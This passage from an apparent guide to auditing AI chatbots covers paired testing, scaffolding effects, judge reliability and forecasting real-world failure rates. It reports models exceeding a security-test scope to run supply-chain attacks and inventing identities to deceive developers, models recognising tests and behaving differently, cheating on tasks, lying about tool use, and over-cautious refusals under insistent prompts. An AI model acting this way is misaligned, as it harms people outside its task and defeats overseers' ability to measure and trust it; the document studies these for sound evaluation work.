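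Seven changes, each made or not, give 128 configurations, so the auditor can't test them all. She can begin by comparing the full deployed configuration with the one she audited. If her finding changes, she can undo one change at a time, starting with those that affect what the model reads or what the customer sees. If the finding holds, she could stop there, although two changes may be offsetting each other. For example, fine-tuning might have made false assurance more common while the filter removed the extra cases. The rate would then rise if somebody relaxed the filter.

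Before running any tests, she should read a few of the prompts the model receives in deployment. This takes almost no effort and can expose a fault that would otherwise take hundreds of test conversations to detect.

### Running both configurations on the same items

Each brief goes through both configurations, and through the audited one twice to measure rerun noise. The judge labels the results without knowing which is which. Suppose the auditor does this with 400 briefs:

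| | Deployed: harmful | Deployed: compliant |
|---|---|---|
| Audited: harmful | 60 | 20 |
| Audited: compliant | 36 | 284 |

The harmful rate is 20% in the audited configuration and 24% in the deployed one. Of the 56 briefs that changed label, 16 more changed to harmful than from it. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 16²/56, or 4.6, which is just significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval for the increase runs from about 0.4 to 7.6 percentage points. With different briefs for each configuration, the margin would have been nearly six points either way, and the increase would probably not have been significant.

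The insurer often hopes that the new configuration makes no difference. A non-significant result doesn't show this, because a small test may have failed to detect a change. Equivalence testing requires evidence that any change is small. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest change that wouldn't affect the insurer's decision. With a measured rate of 20% and a limit of 25%, five percentage points would be a natural choice. She then runs two one-sided tests, one against an increase of five points or more and one against a decrease of that size. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for the change is inside the margin.

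With 400 briefs, 56 label changes and an increase of one point, the interval runs from −2.1 to +4.1, so the configurations are equivalent within five points. With 100 briefs and the same share of label changes, the interval extends about six points either side of the estimate, so even identical rates wouldn't establish equivalence within five points. Establishing equivalence within two points would take at least about 950 briefs.

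### Six models in four configurations

The largest paired comparison of this kind is *Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras of Harvard, which he revised in October 2026. He ran February 2026 versions of six models on four benchmarks:

- BBQ, 800 multiple-choice questions that test for social bias
- TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions
- 500 multiple-choice opinion questions that test for sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user seems to believe
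- XSTest and OR-Bench, 500 requests that test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound harmful.

Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can call simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second call to the same model criticises the answer, which the first call may then revise. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

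Gringras published his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, though he added the sycophancy benchmark in a later addendum. After exclusions, he had 60,112 scored evaluations. Pooled over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for multi-agent and 68.6% for map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points relative to direct answers (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

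The other two scaffolds each lowered it by 0.8 points. Both declines are statistically significant, as even small differences can be with this many evaluations. But their 90% intervals (0.30 to 1.19 points for ReAct, 0.28 to 1.37 for multi-agent) lie inside the two-point margin that Gringras set in advance for differences too small to matter.

Both results are somewhat less reassuring than they look. The ReAct scaffold called the model again only after it used a tool, and only 24% of the runs with the relevant records included a tool call. In the rest, ReAct amounted to a single call with different instructions. The multi-agent average combines changes in opposite directions. That scaffold raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark met the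 two-point standard.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Gringras recorded the text passed between calls in 150 map-reduce runs. In 75 of them, the question the model had to split contained answer options. The options almost never reached the workers. They appeared in none of the 150 prompts to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The workers therefore answered open-ended questions, and the final call, which saw the options, had to turn their answers into a choice.

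To check whether this mattered, he added the options to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
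| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

So the missing options probably explain most of the loss for three models, perhaps some of it for GPT-5.2 and none of it for Llama 4. The note to consider the options may have helped too, since it also changed the prompt. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to have caused the loss. When Gringras asked models to reason at length without splitting the question, accuracy changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions.

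A scaffold's name is a poor guide to its effect. A map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a widely used software framework, also showed the workers the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 4 points with this chain, compared with 28 points under the study's own version. The gap is only 12 questions, but it fits the explanation.

### The same questions without answer options

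In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

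Both formats use the same models and questions, so the differences don't mean the models became less biased or more truthful. A multiple-choice sycophancy question shows the model the answer that would please the user, while the open-ended version leaves the model to write its own. The two versions also use different scoring methods, and the experiment can't separate the effect of format from that of scoring.

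Question format also changed the ranking. In multiple-choice form, GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of the five models, scoring 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus 4.6 (higher is less sycophantic). In open-ended form, Opus led GPT-5.2 by 75.0% to 60.0%. Customers never supply a chatbot with answer options, so someone choosing a model for one would do better to rely on the open-ended result, provided that people have checked the judge's scoring.

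Much of the map-reduce loss may therefore come from a change in measurement. A worker could give a sound answer in its own words, and the final call could then match it to the wrong option. Software sometimes couldn't read the final choice, and the main analysis counts those cases as unsafe. They made up 5.7% of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers under map-reduce, and excluding unreadable answers reduces its loss on these questions from 14.7 points to 10.7.

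But the format experiment doesn't explain the loss by itself, because models scored higher on the open-ended versions of BBQ and TruthfulQA. The loss seems to come from changing format halfway, when open-ended work feeds into a multiple-choice answer.

A fault like this can still harm people. Suppose the insurer uses a scaffold to sort claims into "covered", "not covered" and "refer to a person". If the scaffold leaves the third category out of the workers' prompts, they may settle doubtful claims that the system should have referred. The insurer's chatbot could lose other details in the same way. For example, a customer might mention having asthma and ask whether the policy covers hospital treatment in Spain. If the scaffold passes on the question without the asthma, the chatbot could wrongly tell the customer that they are covered. The missing text changes what the system tells people in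 these cases, so the auditor should count it as a change in behaviour.

### The same calls with different instructions

A deployed system's prompts can matter as much as its structure. Gringras gave six models 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions through a chain of four calls and varied only how insistently the instructions told the model to look for bias or misconceptions.

The most insistent instructions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in every model, by 0.4 points for Opus 4.6 and 18.7 for Llama 4 compared with a direct answer. They lowered BBQ accuracy in every model, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral Large 2. The BBQ losses came mostly from questions whose passage gives the answer. On these, the share of "unknown" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%, so the models had become too cautious.

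The mildest version of the chain changed BBQ scores by less than four points in every model, which suggests that the wording caused the losses. The evidence is weaker for TruthfulQA, where the mildest version accounted for ten of the 18.7 points that Llama 4 lost.

The insurer could see the same effect if it told its chatbot never to mislead customers. The chatbot might give fewer false assurances because it stopped confirming cover, even where the policy plainly provides it. The auditor's paired briefs should therefore include questions whose correct answer is yes.

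### What the averages hide

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points. The table shows the share of answers in which each model resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

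Each figure comes from nearly 500 questions, so chance can't explain the two large shifts. Opus falls from first place to third, and Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 0.5. Map-reduce does affect sycophancy in Opus and Llama, so a buyer who read that it has no effect would be misinformed about both models.

One possible cause is that the sub-questions sometimes repeat the user's politics, values or opinions. They did so in half of Opus's cases, and Opus resisted the user's view in 18.7% of those cases, compared with 46.0% of the others. Gringras made this comparison only after seeing the data, and the questions whose sub-questions repeated the user's views may already have been harder.

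Averages over benchmarks have a similar problem. Map-reduce lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points and raised the XSTest and OR-Bench score by 8.4. The overall loss was 7.3 points with benchmarks weighted by their number of questions, but would have been a little under five with equal weights. The 8.4-point improvement is also ambiguous. GPT-5.2 wrongly refused fewer harmless requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%), but Llama 4 refused fewer harmful ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%), which a company worried about misuse would not consider an improvement.

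The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. The scaffold figure reflects an average effect, and the effect on any one model could differ widely from it. Gringras also estimated how reliably a single score combining the four benchmarks would separate the systems. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.879). Because that interval ranges from no reliability to high reliability, the study can't support a deployment decision based on the combined score, but it doesn't rule out that such a score could work.

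### Scoring and limits of the scaffolding study

An earlier version of the paper detected refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench with a keyword rule. The revision uses a language model as judge, as the original plan had specified. Across 11,622 responses, agreement between the two methods had a kappa of only 0.35. Gringras reports that the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings, because it misclassified the wordy reasoning of scaffolded models as partial compliance.

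A judge's error rates can therefore change with the scaffold even when the model stays the same, so the auditor needs human labels from both configurations. The new judge is also open to doubt. When GPT-5.2 rescored 50 responses from these benchmarks, its labels agreed with the original ones at a kappa of 0.49.

The study has other limits. Gringras built the scaffolds himself as simple versions, without outside search or the other features of commercial products, and each came with its own prompts. He excluded Gemini 3 Pro's sycophancy results because a different model had answered those questions. Claude Opus 4.6 helped to build the test software and was also one of the models tested, though the map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points when its results are excluded. The study also doesn't cover deception or dangerous capabilities. Its figures are good evidence that a configuration needs its own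 test, but they can't be used to adjust another system's score.

### When the deployment defines harm differently

The standard can change while the chatbot stays the same. Suppose the insurer expands into a country whose regulator treats any reassurance as misleading unless the chatbot quotes the relevant clause. "You should be fine", which was borderline before, is now a violation. The obvious solution is to put the new definition into the judge's rubric and relabel the stored transcripts.

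Judges may not follow a changed definition of safety. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave two altered definitions to 13 judges (ten general language models and three safety classifiers). One definition made all content about self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a request for help. One dataset contained 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. People had recorded the topic and severity of each request, so the researchers could work out the correct label under any definition.

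Given new definitions, the judges changed about 5% of their labels on average, when they should have changed more than 15%. Their accuracy was up to 15 points lower than under the original definition. Removing the original definition from the prompt changed accuracy by no more than two points. The judges had apparently been applying the idea of safety they learned in training, which happened to match the original definition. High agreement with human labels therefore doesn't prove that a judge is using its instructions.

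Alloula and colleagues then removed the word "safety" and asked the judges to sort the same content into categories A and B. The judges changed more than twice as many labels as before in response to the altered definitions, though still fewer than they should have. Most judges also easily applied a rule that only mentions of ball sports are unsafe. So they could apply a new rule, but had difficulty when it conflicted with what they already treated as safe.

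This is compatible with Zhang's finding that rewording a judge's prompt can move a harmful rate by 20 points, because a judge can be sensitive to phrasing and still insensitive to a change in meaning. Some instructions do affect verdicts, since asking for unambiguous evidence raised the compliance rate in the ASSERT audit. The judges in Alloula and colleagues' study also had to answer without explaining their answers, and a judge that works through the rubric step by step might do better. Models probably also have weaker preconceptions about travel insurance than about self-harm.

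The insurer's auditor can test her own judge first. She has claims handlers label 200 transcripts under both the old and new definitions. Suppose the handlers change 30 transcripts from compliant to harmful under the new definition, but the judge changes only ten of them. The true harmful rate has risen by 15 points, but the judge's labels show a rise of five. She could then try neutral category names or another judge, and retest on the same 30 transcripts. She shouldn't choose the new judge on general accuracy alone, because Alloula and colleagues found no correlation between a judge's accuracy and whether it follows a changed definition. If no judge follows the new definition, people have to label the transcripts it affects.

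### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Evaluators sometimes remove a product's safeguards on purpose. In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out attacks that nobody asked for. The model's task was to run a security test on a limited set of targets in a simulation. AISI counted how often it went beyond that task and completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. The classifiers that normally block such activity were turned off.

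According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply to use its best judgement as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

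These results show that the underlying model can carry out supply-chain attacks without being asked, and that it did so more often than its predecessors in these simulations. They don't give a rate for the product OpenAI sells. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (AISI, 2026) states that the safeguards missing from the test would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. AISI also notes that Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation and acted differently as a result.

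Estimating the product's rate from Astra's 29.2% requires knowing how many of these attacks the safeguards would stop. If they stopped 90%, Astra's rate in the same simulation would be about 2.9%. If they stopped only 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks, Sol's rate would be 3.8%, which would put it above Astra. These estimates assume that a blocked model gives up, but it might look for another route. However, a long attack also gives a filter many chances to intervene.

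A test without safeguards is still useful to anyone who has to plan for the safeguards failing. Its results also stay relevant when the developer changes the filter, while results from a test of the full product may not. To learn about the product, an evaluator has to repeat the same scenarios with the safeguards on, and then again with someone trying to get around them.

Tested and deployed configurations rarely differ only in their safeguards. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. The models, again with their safeguards disabled, had to take administrative control of part of it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's result puts its success rate on this network at 74%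 or more with 95% confidence, so variation between runs is a minor concern.

The differences between the cyber range and a real network matter more. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several that made the task easier: no security team responded to the attack, one of Windows' protections was off, and a configuration error gave the models better access than AISI had intended. Other differences work in the opposite direction. AISI notes that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the models' results, and real companies have careless users and neglected old systems. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the models could do to a real company.

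Passing results need the same care. A September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. If the insurer's supplier reports a clean audit with the filter on, the auditor should also ask for the results with it off. A chatbot that produces no false assurances with the filter on or off depends much less on the filter than one that produces them in 20% of conversations and has them all blocked.

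## Estimating how often the behaviour will occur in real use

Suppose the auditor has tested the same version of the chatbot that customers use and has corrected for her judge's errors. The insurer now asks how many real conversations will contain a false assurance. Her 20% describes only her own mix of simulated customers, however many of those conversations she runs. Fogliato and colleagues require a separate argument to connect an audit to real traffic. This argument can fail, they add, if the software that writes the test cases produces too many of the situations that are easiest for it to construct.

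### Reweighting the audit

The auditor has to say which conversations she wants to describe, how they divide into kinds (strata), and why she expects the chatbot to fail as often in real conversations of each kind as in tests of that kind. She might choose all conversations with English-speaking customers over the next year and sort them by what the customer is doing. She can get each kind's share of real conversations from the insurer's logs.

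| Kind of conversation | Share of tests | Failure rate | Share in use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | One third | 2% | 90% | 1.8 points |
| Question about an exclusion | One third | 10% | 8% | 0.8 points |
| Customer insists on excluded cover | One third | 30% | 2% | 0.6 points |

The insurer's chatbot has an average failure rate of 14% over the tests, but its estimated rate in real use is 3.2%. Reweighting can also reverse a ranking. A rival chatbot that fails in 4%, 6% and 8% of conversations in the same tests does better than the insurer's in the audit, with an average of 6%, but worse in real use, with an estimated rate of 4.2%.

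The estimate depends heavily on the ordinary questions. With 100 tests of each kind, their 2% failure rate comes from two failures, and one more would raise the estimate by 0.9 points. The estimate's 95% margin of error is roughly 2.5 points either way. Making about 240 of the 300 tests ordinary questions would cut that to about 1.8. Auditors who want to find failures usually concentrate on difficult cases instead, which is sensible for that purpose but gives a poor estimate of the overall rate.

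Reweighting cannot estimate the rate in a stratum that the audit never tested. Suppose 5% of real conversations come from customers already in hospital abroad, and none of the briefs covered them. If the other conversations keep their relative proportions, they contribute about 3.0 percentage points to the overall rate, and the hospital conversations could add anything from zero to five. The overall rate is then between about 3% and 8%.

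The estimate will also be wrong if behaviour within a stratum changes. Real customers' ordinary questions may be vaguer than those in the briefs. If the chatbot fails on 5% of them instead of 2%, the overall rate is 5.9%. If the failure rate for insistent customers doubled to 60% instead, the overall rate would be only 3.8%, so the auditor should first compare the ordinary questions in the briefs with real ones.

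### The conditions for carrying a result across

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim's theory of transportability sets out when researchers can apply a result from one population to another. They draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every place where the two populations differ. Reweighting by a variable *Z* works if, once we know *Z* and the treatment, the marked differences tell us nothing more about the outcome. In the insurer's case, the treatment is the chatbot's configuration and *Z* is the kind of conversation, so

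rate in use = sum over all kinds of (audit failure rate for that kind × its share in use).

Every kind of case that occurs in use must also appear in the audit. The formula would not hold under a different system prompt or scaffold, because that changes the treatment.

Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to apply in New York, where people are older. If age is the only relevant difference, they can reweight the results by age group. But reweighting by the wrong variable can make a correct estimate wrong. Suppose confused customers write longer messages and receive more false assurances from the chatbot. If real customers write shorter messages than the simulated ones only because they use phones, they are just as confused, and reweighting by message length would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

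Variables that the chatbot influences cause a similar problem. A customer who receives a false assurance may leave satisfied after two turns, so the number of turns is partly a result of the failure. The auditor should sort conversations by things settled before the chatbot replied, such as the customer's question. The diagram lists assumptions that the insurer can dispute, but it can't prove that she has included every relevant difference.

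### What a clean audit says about rare failures

If each conversation independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%, so the chatbot could still give up to 3,000 false assurances per million conversations. Lowering the bound to one per million would take about three million conversations without a failure.

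These figures assume that the tests have the same mix of conversations as real use. If the auditor divided the 1,000 conversations equally among her three strata, only 333 were ordinary questions, and the failure rate on those could be as high as 0.9%. Ordinary questions make up 90% of real use, so the bound for real use is about 0.8%, or 8,000 failures per million conversations.

The bound also assumes independent tests, and conversations from the same brief aren't fully independent. Suppose the 1,000 conversations are ten runs of each of 100 briefs. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same brief, the conversations are equivalent to about 1,000/(1 + 9ρ) independent tests. If ρ is 0.5, that gives 182 tests and a bound of about 1.6%. If ρ is 1, it gives 100 tests and a bound of 3%. An audit without failures can't be used to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count briefs instead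 of conversations.

Failures in use can also come in clusters, which a bound on the average rate doesn't rule out. If the insurer changes its policy wording and forgets to update the chatbot, thousands of customers could receive the same wrong answer in a week.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. This undermines the argument for reweighting, because the same question from the same kind of customer can then produce different behaviour in the audit and in use, and sorting conversations by topic doesn't remove that difference.

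A model may be able to identify a test without mentioning it, or may mention it without changing its behaviour. In the June 2026 OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured separately whether GPT-5.2 could identify tests and whether it mentioned them. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as coming from a test or not. A monitor checked whether the original model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

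| Source of the transcript | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Real conversations replayed with the model | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all the tests but mentioned only some of them, so a low rate of mentions doesn't show that a test was convincing. The copy relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

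Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, and OpenAI included the results in the model's system card. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because Astra mentioned being tested so often and the testing period was short, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

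Reports on other models also describe increases in awareness, but they don't give comparable rates. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi) describes a large increase in Google's model, with conflicting evidence about its effect. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of US models within months.

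### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The simplest experiment is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's Fable models often cheat and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. It comes from one task, and the line was chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work, so the average effect is probably smaller. The experiment also doesn't show how often Fable 5.2 would recognise a test without the line.

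Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signals that represent being in a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, and had little effect on other tests. Opus 4.6 may therefore be somewhat less safe in use than in tests. But the model may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case it would also run this check with real users.

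Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal signals during an automated audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card's finding that in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, the signals linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do. cheema objects that the card barely estimates whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without those estimates, a reader can't use the 43% to adjust any failure rate.

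Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

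The models' behaviour seems to have depended more on what they thought the test measured than on whether they recognised it as a test. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% where they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen matched the real and test cases only approximately, and some test cases that suggested the wrong purpose may also have been harder. Still, an auditor can't assume that models always behave worse in real use than in tests.

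A model may also be wrong when it says it suspects a test. AISI is investigating whether Astra carried out the simulated supply-chain attacks because it thought the targets were fake. In earlier real incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their task. A model that attacks only targets it believes are fake is still dangerous if it mistakes real targets for fake ones.

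The auditor can work out how much the chatbot's awareness of being tested could affect her results. Suppose the chatbot fails in 5% of tests, recognises half of all the tests as tests, and never fails in those it recognises. Its failure rate in the other half is then 10%, twice the measured rate. If a chatbot recognises 99% of tests, its failure rate in the remaining 1% could be up to 100 times the measured rate, so the measured rate is a poor guide to real use. This calculation assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble real conversations. The auditor also has to know what share of tests the chatbot recognises, which can be much higher than the share in which it mentions being tested.

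### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid most of these problems by building tests from real traffic. They take conversations with an existing model, cut each one off just after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A language model then labels the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies labelled as misbehaviour is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in real use. The researchers can check this forecast after release by labelling the new model's real conversations in the same way.

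The insurer's auditor could do this with 1,000 anonymised chat logs, if customers' consent covers it. She wouldn't have to guess how often customers insist on something false, because they would do so as often in the logs as in real use. But the chatbot's earlier replies in each conversation would come from the old chatbot, and she would see only one reply from the new one, so she couldn't tell whether customers respond to the new chatbot differently.

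Replay is harder when the chatbot uses tools. If it looks up a policy, for example, the auditor has to recreate what the search would have returned that day. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool responses for 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model, asked to pick the real session over the simulated one, chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood then, past tool responses and read-only access to live services. Random guessing would give 50%.

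Tests have to become more realistic as newer models recognise them more often. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The drop was about 57% on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, so awareness visible in the reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that the models didn't express still might.

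### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Few studies compare forecast rates with rates after release, and the main ones come from OpenAI. OpenAI made the forecasts, supplied the judge and checked the results. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business customers, conversations with attachments and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

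Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, forecast and observed rates were closely related, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
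| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have done a search, was too low by a factor of 21. Of the forecasts for all 20 behaviours, nine were wrong by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were underestimates. An auditor who relied on them would have expected too little harm from those nine behaviours.

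The forecasts were better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. For disallowed content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, they got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. With smaller changes included, the forecasts were right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

A simpler rival did about as well at predicting GPT-5.4's rates. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They scored each prediction *p* against *K* harmful replies out of *N* using

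loss = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

which is lower when the prediction makes the observed count less surprising. Replay had a lower loss for 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average loss was no better. In terms of the factor by which each prediction missed, replay was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. The insurer wouldn't know in advance which group a behaviour belonged to.

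The timing of the predictions also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but these didn't significantly beat either the difficult prompts or the no-change assumption. They improved the method after release and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the outcomes. The new forecasts clearly beat the difficult prompts at first. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers fixed errors in the comparison, which weakened that result (p = 0.047), and they no longer treat it as confirmatory.

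To find out why the forecasts missed, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because the conversations are the same, any gap between those replies and the real ones must come from the simulation or chance. This gap explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less, but both models served the same product only months apart, so an insurer launching its first chatbot couldn't assume the effect would be as small.

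### Later forecasts and public data

OpenAI has published further forecasts but little evidence of how they turned out. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company says it can't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it has since changed the method. The card gives median errors of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, but these come from replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations, so they measure the quality of the simulation and don't show whether a forecast for a new model came true. OpenAI also forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would show serious misbehaviour more often than GPT-5.5 in internal coding work. It reports that monitoring found an increase of similar size, but gives no figures.

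Outside auditors rarely have private logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used five OpenAI models to replay about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting rates were typically within about a factor of three of those in ChatGPT, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for the behaviours most closely tied to tool use, which WildChat hardly covers. These behaviours include inventing facts, which is close to false assurance, so the insurer's auditor would learn little about her chatbot from WildChat. It would be more useful for estimating how often a model produces harassment.

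Rankings may carry over better than rates. Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge models from several companies on WildChat. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This much agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may partly measure general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions, in which case the agreement is weaker evidence about rare and serious failures.

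### What monitoring after release can confirm

Once the chatbot is in use, the insurer can monitor its conversations and compare the results with the forecast. This can reveal a kind of customer that the audit left out, or a failure rate that has risen. The forecast and the monitoring have to cover the same system. OpenAI expects real violation rates to be lower than the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 system card, because those forecasts cover the model without the product's other safeguards. The monitoring also has to cover a long enough period. For a typical behaviour, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more within one model's time in service than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this.

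False alarms distort a monitor's failure rate more than they distorted the judge's rate in the audit, because failures are usually rarer in real use. Suppose 100 of a million conversations contain a false assurance, and the monitor catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags about 1,080 conversations, of which 80 are real failures, so the flagged rate is about 11 times the true rate. People can read the flagged conversations and remove the false alarms.

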